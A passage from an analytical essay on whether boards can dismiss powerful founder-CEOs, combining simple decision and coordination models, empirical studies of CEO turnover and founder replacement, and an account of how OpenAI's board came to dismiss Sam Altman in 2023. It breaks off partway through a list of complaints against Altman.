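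Saatchi is a single case, chosen because it fits the theory, and an advertising agency needs little equipment. A group that leaves an AI developer needs a great deal of equipment and loses time while it rebuilds. Rajan and Zingales point out that a company is well protected if it innovates fast and has a large core of specialised employees, because a departing group's technology may be obsolete before the group is ready to compete. This protection is much weaker if the group's new employer already has the computing power it needs.

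A founder's talent should matter less as a company grows. Zingales observes that, as more people specialise, the critical resource can become the working relationships among them. The staff as a group are then harder to replace than the founder. But if they can move to another company together, the founder can still be powerful simply as the person they would gather around.

Rajan (2012) argues in *The Corporation in Finance* that outside owners gain effective control only when a company can function without particular individuals. In his account, an entrepreneur first builds a company unlike its competitors, which makes her and her colleagues hard to replace. She then standardises the work so that others could do it, because investors will pay more for shares in a company that can run without her. An AI developer that expects its main products to become obsolete within a year or two may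 have little work that it can standardise.

### Power that rests on belief

A chief executive may be safe from dismissal because investors believe, even wrongly, that nobody else could do the job as well. In *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, Hamdani and Kastiel (2023) define a "superstar CEO" as a chief executive who the market believes is uniquely able to produce superior returns. They take no position on whether the belief is true. Their argument excludes founders who hold a majority of the votes, since those founders have power regardless of what the market believes. *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) attributes superstar CEOs' authority more to charisma than to the size of their shareholdings.

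In the dismissal rule, this belief lowers the directors' estimate of *S*. It affects independent directors as much as the chief executive's friends, because loyalty to shareholders gives them no reason to remove the person shareholders think their returns depend on. So adding independent directors, the usual remedy for a weak board, may achieve little.

Netflix is Hamdani and Kastiel's clearest example. Its co-founder and chief executive, Reed Hastings, held less than 2% of the shares. In 2013, 73% of the votes cast favoured removing him from his other post, chair of the board, and between 2013 and 2020 shareholders gave majority support to 25 proposals on the company's governance. These votes were not binding, and Netflix consistently disregarded them. Yet the same shareholders re-elected Hastings to the board even when a leading adviser to investors recommended against him. The company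 gave way only in early 2022, after its share price had fallen sharply.

This power lasts only while investors believe the chief executive adds value to the company, and it protects him only from the consequences of misconduct that they expect to destroy less value than they think he adds. If investors think he accounts for 5% of the company's value, they will tolerate behaviour they expect to reduce that value by 4%, but probably not by 6%.

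Fame and a large shareholding did not protect John Schnatter, the founder and chief executive of the pizza company Papa John's. He owned almost 30% of the shares and starred in the company's advertisements. In November 2017, the shares dropped 11% after he publicly criticised the National Football League's handling of players' protests, and he lost the post of chief executive. In July 2018, he resigned as chair after the press reported inappropriate remarks he had made on a conference call, and the shares closed 11% higher that day. The board then adopted a measure to stop him from raising his stake and removed his picture from the marketing. But a pizza chain's staff have far less power to take the business elsewhere than an AI company's researchers do, so the case does not show that a board could act as easily against a founder whose employees would follow him.

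Hamdani and Kastiel admit that nobody can draw a clear line between a superstar and a chief executive who is simply good at the job. This is a serious weakness, because the theory is circular if the only evidence that someone is a superstar is that the board didn't act. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using business awards as an independent sign of superstar status. One study found that mutual funds were more likely to vote with management when the chief executive had won such awards, but voting on a shareholder proposal is very different from deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Shareholders may also support a chief executive because they like his plans. Hamdani and Kastiel accept that this could explain why Tesla's investors approved Elon Musk's pay and the company's purchase of SolarCity, in which he was a large shareholder.

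How much misconduct investors tolerate also depends on what they count as harm. Hamdani and Kastiel warn that shareholders may put up with damage to other people if it does not significantly reduce the company's value. Directors with a public mission might want to dismiss a chief executive over such damage, but they could not expect investors to lose confidence in him because of it.

Courts have begun to take this sort of influence into account. In 2018, a Delaware court treated Musk as Tesla's controlling shareholder partly because of his importance to the company's success, although he owned only about 22% of it. Such a ruling subjects a chief executive's own dealings with the company to stricter review, but it does not help directors who want to replace him and fear the consequences.

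### Why a reversible dismissal invites pressure

A chief executive's dismissal may not be final, though the dismissal rule assumes it is. The board can use its appointment power to reappoint him, and his supporters know this.

Let *R* be the value to the board of reinstating the chief executive after a failed dismissal. It is normally lower than *K*, because he returns stronger and the directors who opposed him may have to leave. Suppose *R* is 40, with *S* and *D* still at 80 and 10. Once the board has announced the dismissal, it will reinstate him if standing firm is worth less than 40, which is the case when *q* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. His supporters can therefore force his return without leaving, by convincing the directors that the chance of their leaving is above that level. The same threat would gain them nothing if the dismissal could not be reversed.

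Being able to reverse a dismissal can leave the board worse off, even though a failed dismissal then ends at 40 instead of 10. Let *w* be the chance that pressure forces a reversal, and assume that the staff stay otherwise. The board should then dismiss if *w* is below (*S* − *K*)/(*S* − *R*), or 1/2, which is higher than the limit of 2/7 for a final dismissal. But *w* can be much higher than *q*, because many people who would never resign will join a threat to do so. Suppose a final dismissal has a 20% chance of causing a mass departure. It is then worth 66, more than the 60 from keeping him. If the option to reverse attracts enough pressure to raise *w* to 60%, dismissal is worth only 56, and the board would do better to keep him.

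Economists use the term "influence costs" for the waste that results when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions in their own interest. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) take the idea from earlier work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts and apply it to managers who try to stop the company from selling their divisions. In most organisations, this lobbying ends when the decision is made, but if a dismissal can be reversed, people have a reason to lobby harder after it.

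Rajan describes a similar problem with loans. A borrower can make a promise to repay more credible by borrowing from many lenders who can demand repayment at short notice, because it would be hard to renegotiate with all of them. Similarly, a board would face less pressure if it could make a dismissal difficult to undo. But Rajan also explains that such loans can destroy a sound business when lenders panic over false information, and an irreversible dismissal would likewise leave directors unable to correct a mistake.

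### When employees leave because others are leaving

So far *q* has been a number that the board estimates. In reality it depends on what the employees expect of one another, since a job at a company that has lost most of its experts is worth much less than the same job before. A simple game shows the effect. Each employee chooses whether to stay or leave after a dismissal, and the entries are what that choice is worth to them:

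| Employee's choice | Most others stay | Most others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 20 |
| Leave for a matching offer | 60 | 60 |
| Leave without a matching offer | 10 | 10 |

Without a matching offer, leaving is worth 10 and staying is worth at least 20, so all employees stay, even those angry about the dismissal. A threat of mass resignation is therefore not credible.

A matching offer from another employer, open to everyone, changes this. Each employee now does best by doing what most others do, because leaving is worth 60, while staying is worth 100 if most people stay and 20 if most leave. Both outcomes are therefore self-fulfilling. Every employee would prefer that everyone stay, but each will leave if they think the chance that most others will stay is below one half.

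A mass departure is possible even if employees are not certain of the offer. If they believe it with probability *m*, leaving is worth 10 + 50*m*, which exceeds 20 once *m* is above 1/5. Just above that threshold, a mass departure requires employees to be nearly sure that the others will go. As the offer becomes more credible, they need less confidence that the others will leave.

A public letter can create those suspicions by showing employees how many colleagues have signed and letting them know that everyone else has seen this too. A confidential survey would give the board similar information without affecting the staff in this way. Once most people have signed a threat to leave, someone who privately agrees with the dismissal may still decide that staying is too risky. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees and the staff letter threatening to accept it were therefore more powerful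 together than either would have been alone.

Signing is also much easier than resigning, particularly when the signatories promise to stay if the board reinstates the chief executive. Employees who refuse to sign may be in an awkward position if the chief executive returns. The number of signatures therefore probably overstates how many people would leave, and it is poor evidence of how many admire him. But the directors cannot safely dismiss the letter as a bluff, because the letter itself may lead people to leave.

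Financial incentives can make employees more likely to stay after a dismissal or more likely to leave. Rajan and Zingales (2001) recommend giving employees shares that they keep only if they stay for some years, so that anyone who leaves early gives up part of their pay. But a new employer can cancel this effect by replacing the shares. The shares are also worth less when other employees are expected to leave, so they help hold a company together in good times but can speed its break-up in a crisis. For example, if a dismissal puts a tender offer in doubt, the value of staying with most of one's colleagues might fall from 100 to 70. Employees would then need to be more than 80% sure that the others will stay, up from 50%, before choosing to stay themselves.

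The game leaves out much that would slow a real departure. Employees differ in their savings, families and opinions of the chief executive, and the new employer has to find desks, equipment and computing power for them. Some employees would stay whatever the others did, and enough of them could rule out a mass departure.

A board that asks employees whether they would stay if the chief executive were dismissed may still get a misleading answer. If employees have no outside offer, they could honestly say that they would stay, and the directors could reasonably put *q* near zero. A few days later, the same employees might threaten to resign because they now have somewhere to go and expect their colleagues to go there too, even though their opinion of the chief executive has not changed.

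## What large samples show about dismissed chief executives and lost founders

Boards rarely dismiss chief executives. Theories of entrenchment predict this, but it would also be true if most chief executives were good at their jobs. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher has to know how a company would have done under someone else, which nobody can observe. Some researchers compare thousands of companies and try to control for the differences between them. Others look for events unrelated to a company's results, such as deaths or changes in the law, that remove a chief executive or make one easier to replace.

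Kaplan and Minton (2006), in *How Has CEO Turnover Changed?*, found that 14.9% of chief executives at large American companies left each year between 1992 and 2005, including those who lost their posts through takeovers and bankruptcies. Dismissals among these departures are hard to count because companies seldom admit to forcing someone out, so the number depends on how a researcher interprets the evidence.

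### How costly boards act as if dismissal were

Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, asked how costly a dismissal would have to be to explain boards' behaviour. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he took the chief executives on Forbes's annual pay list from 1970 to 2006 and read the Wall Street Journal's reports of their departures. He counted a departure as a dismissal if the board or the press described it as one, or if it did not involve death, ill health or another job. By this count, boards dismissed about 2% of chief executives a year.

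Taylor then used structural estimation, which means modelling a decision and searching for the values at which the model reproduces the observed behaviour. In his model, directors cannot see a chief executive's ability, so each year they revise their estimate of it using the company's profits relative to its industry and anything else they can observe, such as market share or unfinished projects. They dismiss the executive when the estimate falls far enough to justify the losses that dismissal causes. The company loses money on severance pay and search fees, and its work is disrupted. The directors may personally lose a friend or a business ally, and Taylor treats this personal loss as entrenchment.

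According to Knowledge at Wharton, boards behaved as if a dismissal cost $1.3 billion, of which only $300 million was a real cost to the company. Taylor's own summary gives only a lower limit for the total, $200 million. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but in both accounts most of the cost comes from entrenchment, and removing entrenchment would raise shareholder value by an estimated 3%. The dismissal rate would rise from 2% a year to 13%, but profitability would improve by only 0.5%, because a bad chief executive does some damage before the board recognises the problem and each extra dismissal has real costs.

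The weakest part of this estimate is the label "entrenchment". Taylor inferred entrenchment from the reluctance that remained after he had allowed for the real cost of replacing a chief executive, not from observed friendships between directors and chief executives. But real costs show up in profits only when a company changes its chief executive. If directors keep a chief executive because they expect staff to leave with him, those departures never happen and profits don't fall, so the model would misclassify a well-founded fear as favouritism. Some of Taylor's $1 billion may therefore reflect directors' fear of losing staff rather than their loyalty to the chief executive.

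In *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, Nickerson (2013) studied the same reluctance as a problem of matching managers to companies. He estimated that the cost of switching lowers the median company's value by 4.8%, four times the estimate from a simpler statistical method. Much of this loss does not appear in company accounts, because it comes from companies and managers staying together when both would do better with someone else.

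Taylor's count of dismissals is probably also too low. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired* (2011) notes that the count leaves out chief executives who retire with six months' notice or whose boards give them time to find another job, and that Taylor thought his criteria missed some forced departures. If boards dismiss more chief executives than he counted, they are less reluctant to do so than he estimated.

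Some companies also differed greatly from the average. Taylor found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies. He suggested that directors of very large companies have public reputations to protect. A company's size alone therefore does not appear to make its chief executive safe. Taylor also found less entrenchment after 1990 than before.

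Owners may still want some entrenchment despite Taylor's result, because a talented person may refuse a job that is easy to lose, especially since dismissed chief executives who go on to run another company typically end up at one 90% smaller. Taylor's model begins after the board has made the appointment, so it cannot show how much job security owners should offer to attract a good candidate.

### Departures that nobody calls a dismissal

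In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) asked how many chief executive departures would not have happened if the company's shares had done well, rather than sorting departures into forced and voluntary. Their main sample covers 2,977 listed American companies between 1993 and 2011, with 4,963 chief executives and 2,727 departures.

Their simpler method assumes that departures from the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with poor performance. Call the departure rate there *P*₀, and the rate at some lower level of performance *P*. The yearly probability of a departure caused by poor performance is then:

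(*P* − *P*₀)/(1 − *P*₀)

In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% of chief executives left each year, against 7.7% in the best. Dividing the difference by the 92.3% who would not have left anyway gives a probability of about 12% that a chief executive in the worst tenth left because of performance that year. Across all companies, such departures averaged 4.4% of chief executives a year, or 38% of all departures. A second method, which allows for some performance-related departures even among the best performers, gives 6.4% a year, or 55% of departures. The usual rule for sorting departures classed only 2.8% of chief executives a year as forced out.

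The economist Robert Parrino devised that rule, which relies on press reports, the chief executive's age and the length of notice. Under it, a departure at 60 or over counts as voluntary unless the press reports otherwise. Yet Jenter and Lewellen found that the rate of supposedly voluntary departures was 13.7% a year among the worst performers and 6.8% among the best. Apparently, many chief executives who "retired" would have stayed if their companies' shares had done better.

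Much of the apparent entrenchment of long-serving chief executives comes from a rule that assumes older chief executives who leave are retiring. Under that rule, forced departures fall from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% after the sixteenth, and earlier researchers took the drop as a sign that chief executives gain power over their boards. Departures caused by poor performance fall much less over the same period, from 7.0% to 5.3%, which weakens this standard argument for entrenchment.

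Boards also give recent returns the most weight when deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Jenter and Lewellen estimate that returns from three years ago count for about a third as much as last year's, and that older returns count for almost nothing. A long record of success therefore gives a chief executive little protection once the shares start to fall.

For founders, the results depend on the kind of departure:

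| Yearly probability | Founders | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure | 11.1% | 12.9% |
| Departure caused by poor performance | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| Departure for other reasons | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| Departure classed as forced | 2.5% | 3.1% |

Founders left after poor results about as often as other chief executives, and the differences in performance-related and forced departures were not statistically significant. They left for other reasons only about half as often, a statistically significant difference. Jenter and Lewellen offer two explanations: founders may enjoy running a successful company too much to retire, or boards may find it hard to force them out over anything except poor returns. The second would be more worrying for a board with a public mission, because its reasons for a dismissal may have nothing to do with returns.

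The founder figures are seriously flawed, however, because Jenter and Lewellen counted as a founder whoever was chief executive when the company first appeared in stock market or accounting databases. This definition includes managers whom investors hired before the company went public and leaves out the founders those managers replaced.

Jenter and Lewellen also examined boards under pressure. In the year or so after an activist investor announced a campaign, the probability of a performance-related departure rose from 6.3% to 11.9%. After large sales by institutional investors, it rose to 10.1%. Corporate misconduct, such as false accounts or the backdating of share options, had a similar effect. But none of these events significantly increased departures at companies that were performing very well. Hamdani and Kastiel's theory of superstar chief executives predicts this, since it holds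 that investors forgive misconduct by someone they think makes them rich. The evidence is limited, because each type of misconduct involved fewer than 200 chief executives, and only some of them ran companies that were performing very well.

The method also cannot show who made the decision. It counts a discouraged chief executive who resigns after two bad years the same as one the board dismissed. Taylor's 2% therefore probably understates how often boards act, while Jenter and Lewellen's higher figures include departures that no board demanded.

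### Legal protections and company value

Other researchers have measured entrenchment from companies' legal documents. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, built an index that gives a company one point for each of six protections:

- a staggered board
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for changes to the charter
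- a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase of the company's shares ruinously expensive
- golden parachutes, large payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover

The data came from six surveys between 1990 and 2002, each covering 1,400 to 1,800 companies that together made up more than 90% of the American stock market. Bebchuk and colleagues compared the index with Tobin's *Q*, the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. After they adjusted for industry and other characteristics, each additional protection was associated with a value about 4% lower. Eighteen other provisions in the same surveys, taken together, showed no such link. An investor who bought companies with no protections and bet against those with five or six would have earned about 7% a year more than the usual risk factors explain.

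Managers of weak companies have more reason to fear a takeover, so low value may lead companies to add protections, rather than protections lowering value. To test for this, Bebchuk and colleagues followed the same companies over time and found that value fell as protections increased. They also found that a high score in 1990 predicted a low value in 1998 to 2002, even after they accounted for the company's value in 1990. But they said their evidence did not establish the direction of causation. A company whose prospects were worsening for some other reason could have added protections before its value fell.

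The underlying data are another concern. In a project described in *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (Talley 2021), legal scholars checked a broader index, based on all 24 provisions, against companies' actual charters. They found it wrong more than 82% of the time, and its link with share returns shrank considerably when they corrected it. The six-point index draws on the same surveys, but they did not retest it because it depends more on bylaws, which they had not yet collected.

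In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Matters in Governance?* (2017), Martijn Cremers, Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe report a different pattern over a longer period, from 1978 to 2008. Protections that directors can adopt alone, such as poison pills and golden parachutes, were associated with lower company value. Those that need shareholders' approval, including staggered boards, were associated with higher value. Cremers, Masconale and Sepe argue that shareholders may agree to limit their own power so that managers can pursue long projects without fear of removal after one bad year, and that this helps most where a company innovates over long periods or depends on specialised employees. AI developers fit that description. But shareholders may also be more willing to approve protections at companies they already trust, so this result doesn't establish causation either.

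Two court rulings gave researchers a rare chance to test whether staggered boards affect company value. In 2010, a Delaware court weakened the effect of staggered boards in a ruling on a takeover fight at the gas company Airgas, and a second ruling restored it several weeks later. If investors think staggered boards harm companies, shares in companies with them should rise after the first ruling and fall after the second. *How do staggered boards affect shareholder value?* (Cohen and Wang, 2013) found evidence of this pattern. An earlier paper, *Staggered Boards and the Wealth of Shareholders* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2011), found the strongest effects at small or underperforming companies and in industries with many takeovers.

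Amihud and Stoyanov (2017), in *Do staggered boards harm shareholders?*, reported that the result lost statistical significance when they excluded a few penny stocks, companies worth less than $10 million, or shares that trade outside the main exchanges. Cohen and Wang (2017), in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value*, replied that it held up in a wide range of tests. The effect is strongest in small companies and may depend on a few tiny ones, so it is a poor guide to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

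More fundamentally, the index is of little use for judging whether a board can remove a founder. Its six protections mainly shield directors and managers together from shareholders and hostile bidders, whereas a dismissal sets the directors against the chief executive. A staggered board could even help directors dismiss a founder who owns most of the votes, because the founder could not easily replace them before they act. Bebchuk and colleagues also left out companies with supervoting shares, because control of the votes may matter more than any of the six protections.

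### When investors replace founders

At start-ups, the first change of chief executive often follows a success. In a study of 202 internet companies, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, Wasserman (2003) found that the chance of replacement rose sharply when a founder finished developing the product and again with each round of outside finance. Founders tend to celebrate both events, according to STVP's *When Founders Are Replaced* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme.

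Selling a finished product takes skills that an inventor may lack, and new investors often want board seats in return for their money. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five board seats within two years. When the company needed more money, the board replaced him with a professional manager, who led the company to a sale for $375 million. Cirne then started another company and made sure he kept control of its board.

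Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko describe how control of a startup's board usually shifts in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2020). Founders control the board at first. Control is then shared, with independent directors able to break a tie, and investors take over in later rounds. Founders who raise money therefore tend to lose the board control that would let them block their own dismissal.

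Founders who keep control may end up with less valuable companies. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, analysed 6,130 American start-ups using surveys from 2005 to 2012. He treated controlling the board and being chief executive as separate levels of founder control. Each level was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower, and the association was stronger at companies at least three years old. If these differences compound, a company worth $100 million when its founder holds neither position would be worth about $61 million to $69 million when the founder holds both.

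Wasserman's explanation is that the best investors and employees demand a share of control, so a founder who refuses to give it up must settle for fewer resources. But founders of weak companies may instead keep control because nobody wants to invest. Wasserman could adjust for a company's permanent characteristics if it answered the survey more than once, but not for changes in its prospects. His theory also predicts that founders keep more control when they contribute more, for instance by attracting staff through their own contacts. A founder with exceptional access to money and talent could therefore keep a high degree of control over a highly valued company.

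Selection is an even bigger problem for studies of whether replacing a founder helps. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* notes that founders of venture-backed companies are replaced much more often than other founders, and that the decision often reflects what investors believe is best for the business. Investors are likely to replace a founder when they expect trouble, so the company may do badly afterward even if the replacement helped, just as hospital patients are less healthy than other people even if their treatment works.

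In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), Michael Ewens and Matt Marx found in a simple comparison that start-ups did worse after replacing a founder. They then compared start-ups whose chances of replacing a founder differed because 14 states had changed their laws on non-compete agreements between 1995 and 2016. These contracts stop employees from joining a rival. When a state makes them easier to enforce, fewer experienced executives are free to join a start-up, so investors have fewer candidates to replace a founder, however good or bad that founder is. In this second comparison, replacing a founder improved performance.

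This is the best evidence that investors are often right to replace founders, but it holds only if non-compete laws affect start-ups solely through the supply of new chief executives. Non-compete agreements also affect whether a start-up can hire engineers and whether its own can leave, either of which could change its performance. The result also applies only to founders whose replacement depended on how many outside candidates were available, so it is weak evidence about founders whom investors would have kept however many candidates they had.

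Replacing a founder can also drive staff away. *Professionalizing entrepreneurial firms* describes how the restructuring that often accompanies the change, with new layers of authority and more formal rules, can alienate employees and lead them to leave. None of these studies measures the separate case in which employees jointly threaten to follow the founder to a rival.

### What deaths and illnesses measure

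Founders' deaths avoid much of the selection problem, because boards do not choose when they happen. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied more than 500 deaths among founders of young Norwegian companies in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013). On average, a founder's death cut sales by about 60% and employment by about 17%. The effect was larger for founders with more human capital and did not fade quickly, which suggests that successors could not easily do what the founders had done.

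In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records of chief executives' hospital stays. Profitability fell while the chief executive was away, and it fell more at growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people. Other senior executives' illnesses did not have a similar effect. Since most patients return, the comparison involves no successor or dispute over control. The measured fall probably understates the harm from a permanent loss, because a company can postpone its hardest decisions for a few weeks.

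Graham and colleagues found that share prices rose when powerful chief executives of listed companies died. This seems to contradict these results, but the companies were very different. A young business may depend on its founder for sales, technical knowledge and bank credit, while a large listed company has other people to do most of these jobs. Share prices also reflect what investors expect from the successor, who may be better.

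Even a perfect study of founders' deaths would not show how much a company loses by dismissing a founder, because employees cannot follow a dead founder to a rival or force the board to bring one back. Suppose a founder's own work is worth 5 to a company worth 100, and a mass departure of staff would lose it another 60. If the founder dies, the company loses 5. If the board dismisses the founder and there is a 30% chance that the staff leave too, the expected loss is 5 + 0.3 × 60, or 23. If the chance is 90%, the expected loss is 59. A study of deaths would find a loss of 5 in both cases. Losing a brilliant founder whom nobody likes may also do the company great harm, but that founder cannot threaten the board with a staff departure.

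Estimates based on founders' deaths can also overstate the value of the founder's work. A death usually comes without warning, while a board planning a dismissal has time to find a successor and arrange a handover. At a small company, the founder's death may lead heirs to dispute the shares or a bank to call in loans. Some of the 60% fall in sales in Norway may therefore reflect this disruption rather than the loss of the founder's skill.

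A better test of the threat that staff will leave together would follow employees after many dismissals and compare places where joining a rival is easy with places where it is harder. The legal changes that Ewens and Marx used in their study suggest a way to make that comparison. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so their staff are unusually free to leave together.

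### What carries over to AI developers

Some conclusions from the large samples should apply to AI developers. Investors in ordinary start-ups regularly replace founders, often soon after a success and probably to the company's benefit. At listed companies, founders are about as likely as other chief executives to leave when returns are poor. Being a founder therefore does not by itself protect a chief executive from being replaced.

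These findings are averages, and there are too few leading AI developers to check whether they apply there. Suppose there were ten such companies and each had a 2% chance a year of dismissing its chief executive. The probability of no dismissals in five years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the rate were 1%, the probability would be 61%. Neither five years without a dismissal nor a single dismissal would therefore be enough to show which rate was correct. Coates and Kraakman (2010), in *CEO Tenure, Performance and Turnover in S&P 500 Companies*, also report that patterns of tenure differ between chief executives with large shareholdings and those with small ones. An average over both groups may not describe either group accurately, and AI developers have founders of both kinds.

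The reasons for dismissal differ too. Almost all of these studies judge a chief executive by profits, share returns or the company's valuation. An AI developer whose revenue and valuation are growing quickly would rank among the best performers. Jenter and Lewellen assume that departures in that group have little to do with poor performance, and misconduct did not significantly increase departures there. The data contain hardly any precedent for a board that wants to dismiss the chief executive of a thriving company for taking risks with public safety.

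AI developers' need for money could make their founders either more or less likely to lose the job of chief executive. In Wasserman's sample of internet companies, each new round of financing made the founder more likely to lose it. But investors who bet tens of billions of dollars on a particular founder may insist that the founder stay. Wasserman argues that founders keep more control when they contribute more, which suggests that a founder who can raise such sums would be in a strong position. Neither of his samples can show which effect is greater, because start-ups in 2003, or even in 2012, needed far less money.

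The greatest difference is who controls the board. In a typical start-up, investors receive board seats along with their shares, so the directors who replace a founder represent the people who will finance the successor. Microsoft had no board seat at OpenAI in 2023. A nonprofit board or a trust can dismiss a chief executive whom the investors want to keep, and the investors can then refuse to fund the company. Typical start-up boards often replace founders partly because they seldom face that conflict, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when a board without money of its own tries to dismiss one.

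## How OpenAI's board came to dismiss Sam Altman

Before his dismissal, Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). By then Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, chief scientist and board member, had been considering Altman's dismissal for months.

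Most of the detailed evidence about the decision comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, filed against OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charity's original mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Lawyers had questioned the main participants under oath before the trial, and jurors watched parts of the recorded testimony.

### A majority could act without a meeting

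The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit business through another company. Investors and employees had no vote on the nonprofit's directors, but they were due nearly all the profit at first. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers described a 2023 agreement that would give Microsoft 49% of the profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received returns of $261 billion. The nonprofit, whose directors would decide whether to dismiss Altman, therefore had little short-term profit to lose.

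The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, made the nonprofit's directors its members too. Only the members could elect or remove a director, with or without cause. A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, which would have given Altman two days to find out its purpose. But the members could act without a meeting or notice once a majority had signed a written consent.

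Dismissing an officer by written consent was harder than removing a director, because Delaware's default rule requires every director to sign. But four of the six members could use their powers as members to sign a consent removing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by signing a second consent.

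These bylaws date from January 2016 and allowed at most seven directors. The board had nine by the end of 2021, so the members had probably amended the bylaws by then. The rule on majorities seems to have survived, since The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* still described it after the dismissal as the basis of the directors' power to add or remove colleagues.

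### How nine directors became six

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings, archived web pages and directors' LinkedIn profiles. Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023, and nobody replaced them.

| Date | Director who left | Directors remaining | Votes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | – | 9 | 5 |
| January 2023 | Reid Hoffman | 8 | 5 |
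| March 2023 | Shivon Zilis | 7 | 4 |
| July 2023 | Will Hurd | 6 | 4 |

Of the six remaining directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and worked there. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed the majority that dismissed Altman.

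Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures produced such a majority. Hermalin and Weisbach's theory predicts that a chief executive who has had a great success will obtain a friendlier board, but Altman's board became less friendly in the year after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

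Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, cited possible conflicts with his investments when he left the board. He had also co-founded Inflection, a rival AI developer. In texts from October 2022 that Heath quotes, Sutskever said he felt "betrayed" by this, while Altman still called Hoffman a good board member. A reader commenting on Loeber's article claims, citing the news site Semafor, that Altman forced Hoffman out. If so, Altman helped to remove a likely supporter. Zilis, who was close to Musk, resigned shortly before Musk announced a competing AI company. Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president.

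Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. But four votes are a majority of seven, so one extra director could have stopped the four only by persuading one of them to change their vote. Two extra directors would have raised the requirement to five votes. It is also unclear how the three would have voted. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with the directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

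The remaining directors tried to fill the empty seats. Heath reports that they considered four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, and contributed significantly to the deadlock. He also hoped to bring Hurd back. By Toner's account, Altman suggested giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign in the meantime, but didn't because the three outside directors objected. This dispute over the empty seats closely resembles the bargaining over vacancies in Hermalin and Weisbach's theory.

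Toner, one of Altman's critics, probably got her board seat through Holden Karnofsky. He had joined the board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose Toner, a former colleague, to succeed him in 2021. Loeber also doubts that Toner and McCauley were independent of each other, because both advised the same research centre on AI governance. He sees a possible conflict of interest too, because Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic.

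### Disputes over D'Angelo and Toner

Altman also discussed removing some existing directors. Toner testified that D'Angelo became a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, used models from OpenAI and its competitors. According to Toner, the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival models would disqualify someone. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who was supervising them. But Loeber, who had no part in the dispute, also thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on Poe.

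In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he found this "not far from obviously inappropriate" and that he had, at least at one point, supported asking her to leave the board. McCauley testified that Altman misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. Removing Toner would have taken four votes. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were in favour, McCauley's would have been the fourth, which may explain why the disputed remark mattered so much. The directors could also check Altman's claim by talking to one another.

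The writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that removing Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint new directors and make the majority permanent. Altman and Brockman would have been two of the five remaining directors, so they would have needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. If Sutskever had joined D'Angelo and McCauley instead, those three could have dismissed Altman without Toner.

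### The complaints against Altman

Toner testified that no single act caused the dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she described a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. In testimony that Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that six incidents had played a part:

- Altman's delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board
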